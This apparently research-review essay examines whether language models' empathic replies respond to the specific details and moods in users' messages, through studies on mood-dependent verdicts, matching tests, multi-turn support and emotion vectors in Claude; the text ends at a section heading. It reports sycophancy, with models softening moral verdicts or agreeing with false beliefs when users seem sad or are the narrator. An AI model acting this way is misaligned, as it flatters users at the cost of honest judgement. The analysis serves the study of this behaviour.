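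GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly. Its labels agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators (kappa 0.78).

One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant got 18 years. When a model was asked to judge the juror, it called the juror's conduct highly unethical. When it replied to the juror directly, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better. When given a note that the juror had been feeling sad, it wrote that a sense of satisfaction was understandable.

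Making the narrator the user, without stating a mood, removed between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the verdicts against the narrator. Adding a stated mood usually increased this share, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, at 17 to 25 points.

Joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, which is odd because a joyful user hardly needs protecting from criticism. Part of the effect may come from mentioning any mood, or from adding any personal remark. Li and colleagues compared each mood with no note, so testing a neutral note, such as a mention that the user has been busy lately, would help separate these explanations.

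Claude changed its verdicts more when the user had disclosed their mood earlier in the conversation than when the background instructions mentioned it. Distress disclosed by the user raised the share of withdrawn verdicts by 16 percentage points.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Here, a user's bad mood mostly made models evasive. For opinions GPT-4o had disagreed with in its independent evaluation, a note that the user was angry raised the share of replies taking no stance by 63 percentage points. That figure comes from only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o seldom disagreed outright.

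When the models were given the user's mood, their replies scored higher on EPITOME's measure of emotional reactions in all 49 combinations of model and mood. But in 46 of them, the emotions in the reply matched those in the post less closely. Li and colleagues suggest that these supportive replies may be emotionally generic, or detached from what the post expressed.

The replies seem to get warmer while tracking the post less closely, but the measure of emotional match is crude. It compares the mix of emotions in the post and the reply, and a good reply to a furious post needn't be furious. The note about the mood also adds new information, so a reply that considers it might reasonably move away from the emotions in the post.

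Other research has found similar results on questions with a right answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes tests that add statements of happiness, sadness or anger to otherwise unchanged questions. Li and colleagues report that expressions of sadness made models less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

### Details that should make no difference

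A sad juror and a cheerful one have done the same thing, so the verdict shouldn't depend on the juror's mood, even if the tone does. The experiments on identity and mood both show that replies depend on the user. Some of that dependence is unwelcome, because a detail about the user affects a part of the reply that it shouldn't.

Some experiments tell a model about the same conflict from each party's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines "moral sycophancy" as judging each party not to be in the wrong when that party tells the story. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies a similar test to 1,591 pairs of accounts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, over matters such as an overhanging tree or a loan, and describes the same facts from both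 points of view. According to *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies have found models affirming both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who is asking.

Models that do this are responding strongly to which party the user is, rather than to what happened. It is fine to comfort both neighbours, since both may be upset about the tree, but it is inconsistent to tell each that the other is to blame. Telling both that they did nothing wrong isn't always a mistake, since people can quarrel without either being at fault, but a model that did it routinely would be failing to track the facts.

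An experiment on tracking needs some edits to the user's message that should change the reply and some that shouldn't, such as changing the breed of the user's dog.

### Naming the feeling or leaving it implied

People often describe what happened without saying how they feel. A bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Uzun, 2026), tests what difference this makes. It uses 24 short scenarios, half of them positive, each in two versions. In one scenario, a person has been looking after their ageing mother for five years and has little time for friends. The second version of that scenario adds "I feel really lonely."

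Two small open models, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, replied to both versions of every scenario. Sixteen evaluators rated the replies from 0 to 10 for understanding (cognitive empathy) and warmth (affective empathy). No evaluator rated more than one reply to the same scenario.

| | Feeling implied | Feeling named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, understanding | 5.45 | 6.31 |
| OLMo-3, understanding | 6.38 | 7.31 |
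| OLMo-2, warmth | 4.17 | 5.38 |
| OLMo-3, warmth | 6.26 | 7.22 |

Naming the feeling raised every average by about one point, probably because the models missed some of the implied feelings. For example, when the caregiver didn't mention loneliness, OLMo-2 acknowledged that caring for a parent is demanding, then listed support groups, respite care and online communities.

However, some of the improvement may come from repetition. Uzun checked whether each reply contained the exact emotion word, such as "lonely". It appeared in 23 of the 48 replies to messages that named the feeling (47.9%), but in only 5 of the 48 replies to messages that didn't (10.4%). As with mentioning a fact, the model only had to copy the word "lonely" to sound understanding.

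The evaluators also read the same version of the scenario as the model. If the message said "lonely", they knew what a good reply should address and could give credit for it more easily. A follow-up study could separate this effect from a real change in the replies by having half the evaluators read each reply next to the other version of the message. The ratings of understanding were also rather unreliable, with poor agreement in three of the four groups of evaluators.

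*EMPA* makes the related criticism that existing datasets often focus on explicit emotion labels and so tend to reward models for matching surface cues.

In speech, tone of voice can convey feeling that the words don't. In *AEQ-Bench*, Luo, Yao and colleagues (2026) played models recordings of the same sentence in different tones, including amused, angry and neutral, with the same written background each time. Someone who says "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" angrily may want sympathy, while a calm speaker may just be stating a view. Another model scored how much the replies varied across tones, from 1 (identical) to 6 (fully adapted, in varied wording). GPT-4o's audio version averaged 2.17, close to the score of 2 given to replies with the same content and small changes of wording.

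An older model, Qwen-Audio, got the highest score for tone, 4.63, mostly by analysing the recordings instead of talking to the speaker, so it detected the tone without offering empathy. GPT-4o's low score is ambiguous because the model may have failed to detect the anger, or detected it and replied the same way regardless.

### Recognising hidden feelings

Models are worse at identifying hidden emotions than apparent ones. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both kinds in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 scored 60.3% on apparent emotions and 31.9% on hidden ones, and no model scored above 38.3% on hidden emotions. The gap was much smaller in Chinese, where GPT-5 scored 66.9% and 57.6%.

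In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the junior colleague as aggrieved. The correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction, a kind of restrained resistance. A reply based on the models' label would console someone who was pushing back.

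But a test of how well models recognise hidden emotions can't replace a test of their replies. When Lv and colleagues compared the nine models' supportive replies in pairs, GPT-5 ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-k2 ranked first in English despite recognising only 23.3% of the hidden emotions.

In one of their examples, a user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. She added that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao identified that contrast as the source of her unstated hurt, while GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then listed solutions. Doubao's reply seems to depend on the birthday detail. Sending the same message without that detail would confirm this if Doubao dropped its remark about the contrast and said something suitable instead.

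### Changing what happened

There seem to be no published experiments that change one fact in a distressed user's message, leave everything else alone, and test whether the concern in the reply changes appropriately. Several studies come close.

Luo and colleagues varied the tone of voice, but they also kept some recordings the same and changed the background. For example, "Then just give him some money" might be about a struggling relative or a political candidate. GPT-4o's replies varied much more with the background than with the tone, scoring 4.85 and 4.38 on two sets of recordings. But these backgrounds differ in nearly everything, so a model could write quite different replies by responding only to the topic.

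Other studies make finer changes, but they ask the model to infer an emotion rather than reply to someone. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) builds eight versions of each background story by varying the outcome and two appraisals of it, with two values for each. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) varies one appraisal at a time, such as how fair an outcome was, and finds that all the models it tests rate the high and low versions accordingly. So models can detect such differences when asked about them, but these studies don't test whether models use them when comforting someone. Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single number in a user's message, the dose of Tylenol the user had taken, but they did so to study the model's internal activity.

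*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) contains matched pairs of scenes that researchers could reuse. In one pair, the emotional version has a man finding that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. The neutral version keeps the people, the objects and roughly the same length, but describes a routine event. Neither version names an emotion. A chatbot that consoled the father in both versions would be responding to words like "daughter" and "college fund". This is a fairly easy test, though, because the neutral version removes everything upsetting at once. A harder test would keep the empty account and change only who emptied it, from a brother to a stranger.

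### When the feeling isn't the expected one

There also seem to be no experiments on replies to unexpected feelings, such as relief at a death. Such experiments would be valuable because a model can often sound perceptive by assuming the user feels what most people would. Someone whose mother has died is usually sad, so a model that always consoled bereaved users for their sadness would usually be right.

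Suppose a user writes, "My mother died on Sunday, after nine years of dementia. Last night I slept right through for the first time since she moved in." A second version replaces the last sentence with "Last night I hardly slept." A third keeps the good night's sleep and adds, "Mostly I feel relieved." If a model tells all three users that grief can be overwhelming, it is responding to little besides the death. A fitting reply to the first version would leave room for relief without insisting on it, since the user may just be exhausted. A model that fails only on the first version has trouble inferring the feeling. A model that also consoles the third user for overwhelming sadness is ignoring a feeling the user stated.

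*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) gives some reason to expect trouble with the first version. It finds that when models label the emotions in people's writing, they often fall back on common ones such as "anxious" or "frustrated", and sometimes miss cues in the context. This is only a hint, because labelling emotions is a different task from replying, as the results for Kimi-k2 show.

### The matching test

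A minimal pair tests one detail at a time. To test several at once, researchers could collect a model's replies to eight messages, shuffle them, and ask a reader or another model to match each reply to its message. If the replies are all the same, the matcher can only guess, and will be right one time in eight. If the matcher is always right, each reply carries three bits of information about which message the model received, equivalent to the answers to three yes-or-no questions, which are enough to pick out one message from eight.

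Results in between are less impressive than they sound. If the matcher judges each reply separately and is right a fraction *a* of the time, the replies must carry at least

3 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂[(1 − *a*)/7]

bits on average. This is a standard result called Fano's inequality, and it applies when *a* is at least one in eight. A matcher that is right half the time guarantees only about 0.6 of the three bits. The replies may carry more, since the matcher can overlook clues. One set of eight is also too few, because someone guessing at random gets three or more right about 7% of the time.

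The messages have to share both a topic and an emotion. Suppose one user has lost a dog, another has lost a job and a third has failed an exam. "I'm so sorry about your dog" is a stock reply, but the word "dog" is enough to match it to the first user's message. If the messages shared a topic but not an emotion, a reply's tone could be enough to match it. The eight versions of each story in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* have this problem, because they differ in outcome and therefore often in emotion.

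So suppose instead that all eight users write that their dog died this morning and that they can't stop crying. Each adds one further detail:

- The user asked the vet to put him down.
- The user had left the gate open, and a car hit him.
- He had belonged to the user's late wife.
- The user has to tell their six-year-old after school.
- The user was abroad and couldn't get home in time.
- The user couldn't afford the operation.
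- The user's other dog is still waiting for him at the door.
- The user had argued with their husband about calling the vet.

The reply "I'm so sorry. He was part of the family, so be gentle with yourself today" could answer any of these messages. But "He didn't need you in the room to know he was yours. Could you ring whoever was with him, and ask how he was at the end?" is clearly a response to the user who was abroad.

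Nobody seems to have published a matching test of empathic replies. Han and colleagues ran a related test with the right and wrong post histories, but it offers a choice between only two replies. Another close analogue, *AffectWorld* (2026), has models generate two videos of what happens next in a scene, changing only what a character feels. It then scores each video's plausibility under both emotions. A video that is equally plausible under both isn't specific to either.

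The matching test has an advantage over asking whether a reply suits the user, because stock replies usually suit the user too. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) includes a similar warning to judges in a rubric for simulated users, that a response "fully compatible with the user can still be generic."

### How a generic reply can pass

A model can also pass the matching test just by repeating a detail the user mentioned. "I'm so sorry that you were abroad and couldn't get home in time. He was part of the family, so be gentle with yourself today" is the stock reply with one detail copied in. A matcher would pair it with the right user every time, although the concern and the advice would be the same for all eight users. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that templated replies nearly always paraphrase the user, so these replies could get a perfect score without any appraisal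 of the user's situation.

One remedy is to delete every restatement of the user's facts before the matcher reads the replies. A stock reply with copied details would lose those details, and the matcher would have to guess. The suggestion to ring whoever was with the dog would remain, and the matcher could still use it to identify the user who was abroad. Researchers would need to keep inferences like "You must be terrified", though, because deleting them would remove some of the appraisal the test is meant to detect.

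This stricter test still doesn't measure whether a reply is good. If a model scolded the user who left the gate open, the matcher could easily pair the reply with that user's message. LLaMA-3-70B's tendency to mention "filial piety" would also help a matcher identify users from Confucian cultures. *AffectWorld* addresses this problem by combining specificity with how plausible each video is under its own emotion, so that a video can't score well just by being distinctive. A test of empathic replies could also ask independent readers, or better still the users themselves, how well each reply suits the message it answers.

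A low score isn't always a fault either. The user who had the dog put down and the one who couldn't afford the operation may both be wondering whether they failed the dog, and the same few sentences might help them both. A matcher would confuse the two replies, so researchers should decide beforehand which of the eight users need different things.

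## Whether models keep adapting over a conversation

A supporter has to consider everything the person has said, not just the latest message. Suppose the dog's owner writes that the dog died this morning, and the chatbot replies that there was nothing they could have done. Two messages later, the owner mentions that they asked the vet to put him down. The chatbot's reassurance no longer fits, because the owner did make a choice. If the owner then writes, "I just went to fill his water bowl," a few words may be enough, but if they ask how to help their other dog, they want advice.

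To keep adapting over a conversation, a model has to use earlier details, revise its replies when the user corrects it, and choose when to ask questions, give advice or reply briefly. A chatbot normally receives the whole transcript with each new message. This gives it access to the early details, but it can also easily repeat stock phrases from its own earlier replies.

### Users who rated every reply

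For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large technology company to use a chatbot whenever they wanted help for about four weeks. The 109 people who finished had 695 conversations about tasks, work problems and personal troubles. The conversations averaged ten turns. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy from 1 to 5, overall and on seven dimensions. One dimension, relational continuity, covers recalling details from earlier exchanges and using them in the present one.

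One participant, discussing their dog's unusual behaviour, mentioned sometimes cutting walks short. The chatbot brought this up later, which the participant said "made me feel heard". Another participant was worried about several projects, got seven suggestions, and replied that this was overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more, a reply the participant rated "Poor". The chatbot had responded to the correction, since the second list was shorter, but the participant wanted acknowledgement and was still getting a list.

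Conversations with at least one poor turn received overall empathy ratings about 0.66 points lower, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the participant's characteristics. That difference covers poor ratings on any dimension, so it doesn't measure the effect of forgetting alone. "Very poor" ratings were most common for relational continuity, but they made up only 2.2% of the turns that participants rated on all seven dimensions. Participants also gave very similar ratings across the dimensions, so a low rating for continuity may partly reflect general annoyance. Conversations with a poor turn were also longer, perhaps because the user's problem was harder.

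Of the 672 conversations that Suh and colleagues could anonymise, 604 had an average rating of good or very good. Before each reply, one of the four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, noted the user's intent and details to remember. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 or Llama 2 without such notes. But GPT-3.5 was a weaker model than GPT-4, so the notes may still have helped.

These ratings can't show that a late reply depended on an early detail. A minimal pair of conversations could test this. In one, the first message would say that the owner had the dog put down, and in the other, that the dog died in his sleep. The next several turns would be identical and would not mention how the dog died. If the owner then wrote, "I keep thinking about this morning," a model still tracking the first message should reply differently in the two versions.

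### The same warmth again

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models' single replies mostly follow one template. A user might not notice this in one reply but find it grating by the tenth. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 82 young Korean adults each exchange answers to 33 personal questions with GPT-4o, from shallow to deep, in three stages of about 15 minutes. GPT-4o used a persona that resembled the participant, contrasted with them or was neutral. Participants rated how close they felt to it after each stage and gave interviews at the end.

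The 29 participants in the first study talked to an unmodified GPT-4o. Many described generic validation and a formulaic tone. One said that it was "picking keywords from what I said" and returning surface-level empathy, which means mentioning what the user said without appraising it. Each reply contained some acknowledgement or validation, so the problem showed only over several turns. The same participant complained that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?", though the experiment's long list of questions probably encouraged this. Participants still felt closer to GPT-4o after each stage, so feeling closer is poor evidence that replies are specific.

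In the second study, with 53 new participants, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote each draft before sending it. Its instructions were to sound more conversational and to offer empathy only when the user's concern suited its persona. Formal language almost disappeared. After the first stage, participants felt closer to the chatbot than those in the first study had, but this difference was no longer significant by the third stage. Some participants also complained that the chatbot was too positive or agreeable to seem sincere. Among those whose chatbot had a persona similar to their own, 10 of 16 reported this, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study.

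Hong and colleagues link this to a rise in phrases of agreement, which nearly doubled for similar personas but rose by only a quarter for contrasting ones. But both groups ended with the same agreement score, 0.20, because the similar personas had started lower. The amount of agreement alone therefore can't explain why the discomfort was concentrated in the similar group. The two studies also used different people, and the rewriting step changed several things at once, so it's unclear which instruction caused the problem.

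Scores from an automatic scorer based on EPITOME did not differ significantly between the conversations of 20 participants who described hollow or excessive empathy and those of 9 who didn't. The sample is small and the scorer used English translations, but the result fits the earlier evidence that such scorers mostly detect warmth.

Training can reduce repetition. Zhan and colleagues rewarded two small models for the quality of their replies and for varying their supportive moves from turn to turn. The larger model repeated moves from one turn to the next 26.3% less than with ordinary prompting, and empathy scores rose across both models. But a model could vary its moves without regard to what the user needs, so less repetition doesn't show that its empathy tracks what the user said.

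### When warmth fades

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, tested whether empathy lasts over conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns in two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The effect of written instructions on how to be empathic weakened as the conversation grew, perhaps because the instructions became a smaller part of the text the models were processing. Versions the researchers trained on empathic conversations changed much less, but they had an advantage because the scoring models had been trained to favour the same patterns of empathy.

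In one example, a user with cancer asks how checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy, work. The untrained model only explains how they work. The trained one also praises the user for learning about treatment and adds, "you're not alone in this journey." The paper counts this as a success, but the sentence would suit any patient, and someone who asks how a drug works may only want an explanation. When a user turns to practical questions, a model that stays just as warm may be failing to track the change, since becoming less warm can be the appropriate adjustment.

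*EmoHarbor* (2026) tested a Chinese model, Doubao-Pro, with simulated users for up to 15 turns. Most scores fell only slightly over the conversation, while the replies became much more repetitive. The simulated users could leave early, and those who did usually left because the support was failing. The later turns therefore come mostly from conversations that were going well, so the scores probably make the model look more stable than it was.

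### Form and function

According to *HEART* (2026), models "mirror the form of empathic behavior more faithfully than its function". The study stopped 300 support dialogues just after the seeker had spoken and had people and models write the next reply in one to three sentences. Raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. The writers had several turns to draw on, but nobody answered their replies, so the study didn't measure how the replies affected a seeker, which is surely part of their function. The paper acknowledges that it evaluates how empathic replies sound, not how supported people feel.

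The specificity scores don't fit the conclusion well either. The study's "attunement" dimension measures whether a reply tracks the details and emotional signals in the dialogue or just offers generic reassurance. Judge models gave the scores below, and higher is better.

| Writer | Attunement | Empathic responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 68.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| Best human reply | 51.2 | 50.7 |
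| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 47.9 |

Attunement was GPT-5's best dimension and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst, so generalizing about models would hide a large difference. The judges may be too generous, because when they disagreed with human raters, they tended to prefer warm but generic replies. But the human raters, who never saw the rubric, also chose models' replies more often than people's (46.8% against 35.8%).

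The main evidence for the conclusion is that people used 15 supportive strategies more evenly than models did. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. This doesn't show that people adapted better, because someone who chose strategies at random would also use them evenly. The difference could also have come from how the replies were produced. The human replies came from 12 people, whose different habits would even out the total, and the models had instructions to acknowledge feelings.

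A more relevant test used 20 dialogues that the researchers rewrote to make the seeker hostile or resistant. Models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere, while people more often named the tension or set a boundary. Leading models outperformed the average person on the ordinary dialogues but only matched the average person on these. This is some evidence that people adapt better when a seeker pushes back, though the paper describes this part as exploratory. Overall, its data support the claim that models use a narrower range of moves, but not the broader claim about form and function.

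### Saying very little

Counsellors often reply with only "I see" or "that sounds difficult" so that the client can go on. These replies could be identical for every client, but when the counsellor uses them depends on the client. A measure that looks for details in each reply would miss this kind of tracking.

*When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) counted these brief acknowledgements in seven sets of counselling dialogues. They made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in transcripts of spoken English sessions and 4% to 5% in Chinese and Japanese text chats between people. They were almost absent from four sets written by language models.

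Qi then selected 284 points in Chinese conversations and 300 in Japanese ones where a human counsellor had replied briefly, and had GPT-5.4 generate the next reply. Judge models classified whether each reply was a brief acknowledgement and scored its quality with a rubric from earlier research, on which the highest possible average is 2.25.

| Writer | Brief replies, Chinese | Brief replies, Japanese | Quality, Chinese | Quality, Japanese |
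|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be brief while the client is still talking | 97% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Human counsellor | 100% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.4's ordinary replies in Chinese averaged 132 characters, compared with about 5 for the counsellors, and scored almost perfectly on the quality rubric. Training a model to do well on this rubric would teach it never to just listen.

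A single instruction changed GPT-5.4's behaviour almost completely, so it can write brief replies. It is less clear whether it can identify when they are appropriate, because the counsellor had been brief at every test point. A model that always answered "I see" would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include points where the client needed a question or advice. The counsellor's choice also isn't always the best one, and Qi warns that repeated replies like "Hmm" can irritate people.

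Training data seems to affect how often a model replies briefly. A small model that Qi trained on Japanese conversations between people gave brief replies at 83% of the Japanese test points, while a Chinese counselling model trained on synthetic dialogues gave none at the Chinese test points.

### Therapy sessions with real people

A therapist has to fit a method to the client over a whole session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with a chatbot. CBT helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviours. The students had real worries, such as anxiety about giving presentations, and the sessions averaged 49 messages.

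In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues, trained graduate students scored transcripts of 65 chatbot sessions on a standard scale of therapist competence, where 40 out of 66 is adequate. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. There was no significant difference when the chatbot was compared with only the six best-conducted studies of human therapists.

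Dolan reports that the chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and validation, but worse at identifying the client's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights and adapting techniques to them. This is close to the difference between sounding concerned and adjusting to the person. However, the raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and different raters had scored the therapists, who worked with different clients. A second model also signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase of the session, based partly on elapsed time, which may explain some of the poor fit.

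*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) found a different pattern when psychologists compared chatbots with human peer counsellors in CBT sessions. The peers showed more empathy, partly through small talk and stories about themselves, while the chatbots followed CBT techniques more closely. The two studies may disagree about empathy because they used different comparison groups. But in both, the chatbots had difficulty adapting to individual clients. In the 2024 study, they misread cultural cues and struggled to keep the sessions collaborative.

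### Seekers who are hard to help

Some people who seek support answer in a few words, reject every suggestion or avoid the real issue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, asked eight experienced counsellors to play such clients in conversations with Chinese support chatbots. The counsellors complained that the chatbots offered brief empathy and then gave advice too early, and that they repeatedly validated the client, which could reinforce a one-sided view.

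The researchers then built a simulated seeker with these traits and tested 17 systems on 50 cases each, with both this seeker and a more cooperative one. A judge model scored the conversations from 1 to 5. The table's scores with cooperative seekers are calculated from the reported percentage drops.

| System | Adaptive strategies, cooperative seeker | Adaptive strategies, difficult seeker | Grounded in the seeker's words, difficult seeker |
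|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| SoulChat2.0 (a counselling model) | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.4 got the maximum score with cooperative seekers, so tests that use only such seekers can't reveal its limits. In one conversation with a difficult seeker, it asked an exploratory question, which the seeker rejected, wanting concrete help instead. GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and suggested things to say to the seeker's mother. When the seeker insisted that these wouldn't work, it switched from ways to persuade the mother to ways to set boundaries with her. EmoLLM, a counselling model, kept recommending communication, patience and relaxation after the seeker had called such suggestions impractical.

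Even GPT-5.4 scored only 1.5 for improving the seeker's mood. This is partly due to the test's design, because the simulator had a 30% probability of making the seeker's emotional state worse at each turn. The adaptation and grounding scores are more informative about tracking, since a reply can respond to the specifics of what the seeker said even if the seeker rejects the reply.

### Whether these studies underrate current models

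Several of the worst results come from old models. Suh and colleagues used GPT-4 and weaker models, and Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o. With the same difficult seekers, GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as GPT-4o for adapting its strategy, and GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on attunement in *HEART*. Current models may therefore validate less mechanically than GPT-4o did in *MATE*. But GPT-5.4 still tended to write too much, and it never gave a brief acknowledgement in Chinese or Japanese until Qi's instructions called for one.

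Simulated users can distort the results in either direction. Yang and colleagues argue that the usual ones are too cooperative and make chatbots look better than they are, but their own simulated seeker may be harder to console than most real people.

It is unclear whether short sessions make models look better or worse at adapting. A longer conversation gives the model more information about the user, and one of Suh and colleagues' participants found that replies came closer to what they wanted over several turns. But it also gives the model more details to lose track of and more chances to repeat itself. The results for GPT-5.4 don't settle this, because the model either continued a fixed transcript or talked to a simulated seeker for at most 20 turns. Neither test shows how well it would remember and respond to a real person's troubles over several weeks.

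## What models represent internally before an empathic reply

A model might write "I'm so sorry to hear that" because of something this user said, or it might send the same words to anyone. Comparing replies can distinguish these cases only if the wording differs, but a difference can appear inside the model before the first word of the reply. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found internal signals that change with a single detail of the message, and a "loving" signal that rises before the reply regardless of what the user feels.

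### Building a vector for each emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topic alone couldn't distinguish one emotion from another.

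The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity at each layer. They averaged over the tokens of each story from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *μ*ₑ is the average over all the stories about emotion *e*, and *μ̄* is the average over all 171 emotions, the vector for *e* is

*v*ₑ = *μ*ₑ − *μ̄*.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories.

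Some of what remained was unrelated to emotion. To find it, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and calculated the main patterns of variation, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, using enough of them to explain half the variance. They then removed the part of each vector *v*ₑ that lay along these patterns by subtracting (*v*ₑ · *p*) *p* for each pattern *p*. This made the readings less erratic from token to token, but the main findings held without this step.

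To use a vector as a probe, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vector and the model's activity at a given token. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A vector built this way could still be detecting vocabulary, since a story that avoids the word "sad" may be full of words like "tears". In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build 1,036 vectors in each of six open models from three families, using pairs of stories that express opposite concepts. Word counts alone could usually tell the two sides of a pair apart. For ten of the pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 words that best distinguished the two sides with neutral fillers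 such as "thing" and "place", then recalculated the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, and the figure for empathy towards the vulnerable was 0.97. So these vectors don't depend on a few giveaway words, although subtler differences in wording may still contribute.

### The last token before the reply

In the tests on Claude, the word "Assistant" and a colon mark the start of the model's turn. When the model processes that colon, it has the user's whole message but hasn't written any of the reply, so what it represents at that point can't be a reaction to its own sympathetic words.

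Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors at the colon for twelve messages, including the one about the dog that died after fourteen years. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out, such as "sad" for the dog and "afraid" for a break-in. Good news raised "happy" and "proud", while betrayals produced a more complicated mixture.

This is only weak evidence that models track the specifics of what the user said. The twelve messages differ in almost everything, and a model could get the right emotion for most of them from the topic alone, such as sadness for a dead dog or fear for a burglar.

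### The same message with a different dose

A sharper test varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active at the colon and the "calm" vector became less active.

In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, so the two messages differ by a single digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was largest at the colon.

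The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so a model that picked up only the user's mood would have treated both the same. The signal must therefore reflect what the dose means for the user. This is close to appraisal, and it is the study's clearest result on whether models track the specifics of what a user said. But it concerns danger, which there are many reasons for a model to detect. A model might be less sensitive to whether a bereaved user was present at the death.

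Larger numbers might also affect the vectors regardless of what the numbers measure. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, and added a version in which the user had walked some number of steps. In all three models, the vectors they plotted rose with the drug doses and stayed nearly flat for the steps.

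However, they ranked all 1,036 vectors by how much each rose with the doses minus how much it rose with the steps, then plotted the top two for each model. Some of the contrast therefore comes from the selection itself. They also plotted a random direction, which stayed flat, but a single random direction is a weak control. The top two of 1,036 random directions, ranked the same way, would have been a fairer comparison.

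Junyuan Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, avoided this problem by choosing the emotions in advance. Hong rebuilt the 171 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on six messages, each containing a number that varied, such as a dose of Tylenol or the hours someone had gone without food. For each message, Hong predicted whether "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" would rise or fall as the number grew, and 19 of the 24 predictions were right. Twenty of the 24 trends were strong, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. Guessing would give 12 correct predictions on average, well below Hong's 19, though the four emotions aren't independent of each other.

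### A party after a hard year

The dose is near the feeling it affects, but in a real message the important detail may come several sentences earlier. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two messages from someone who has been married for ten years. Things have been "really hard" lately in one message and "really good" in the other. In both, the person then uses the same words to describe a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and to ask what to do.

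At the word "hard" or "good", the early layers differed most. Over the identical words about the party that followed, the early layers hardly differed but the later layers still did, so the model represented the same sentence differently depending on what came before it. At the colon, the "happy" vector was much more active after "good" than after "hard".

A model that responded only to the latest sentence would have treated both users as people planning a party. Claude evidently carried something over from the first sentence, but it may have been little more than a mood. The result doesn't show that the model connected the two facts, for instance by representing how awkward it is to celebrate a troubled marriage in front of friends.

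### Negation, and whose feeling it is

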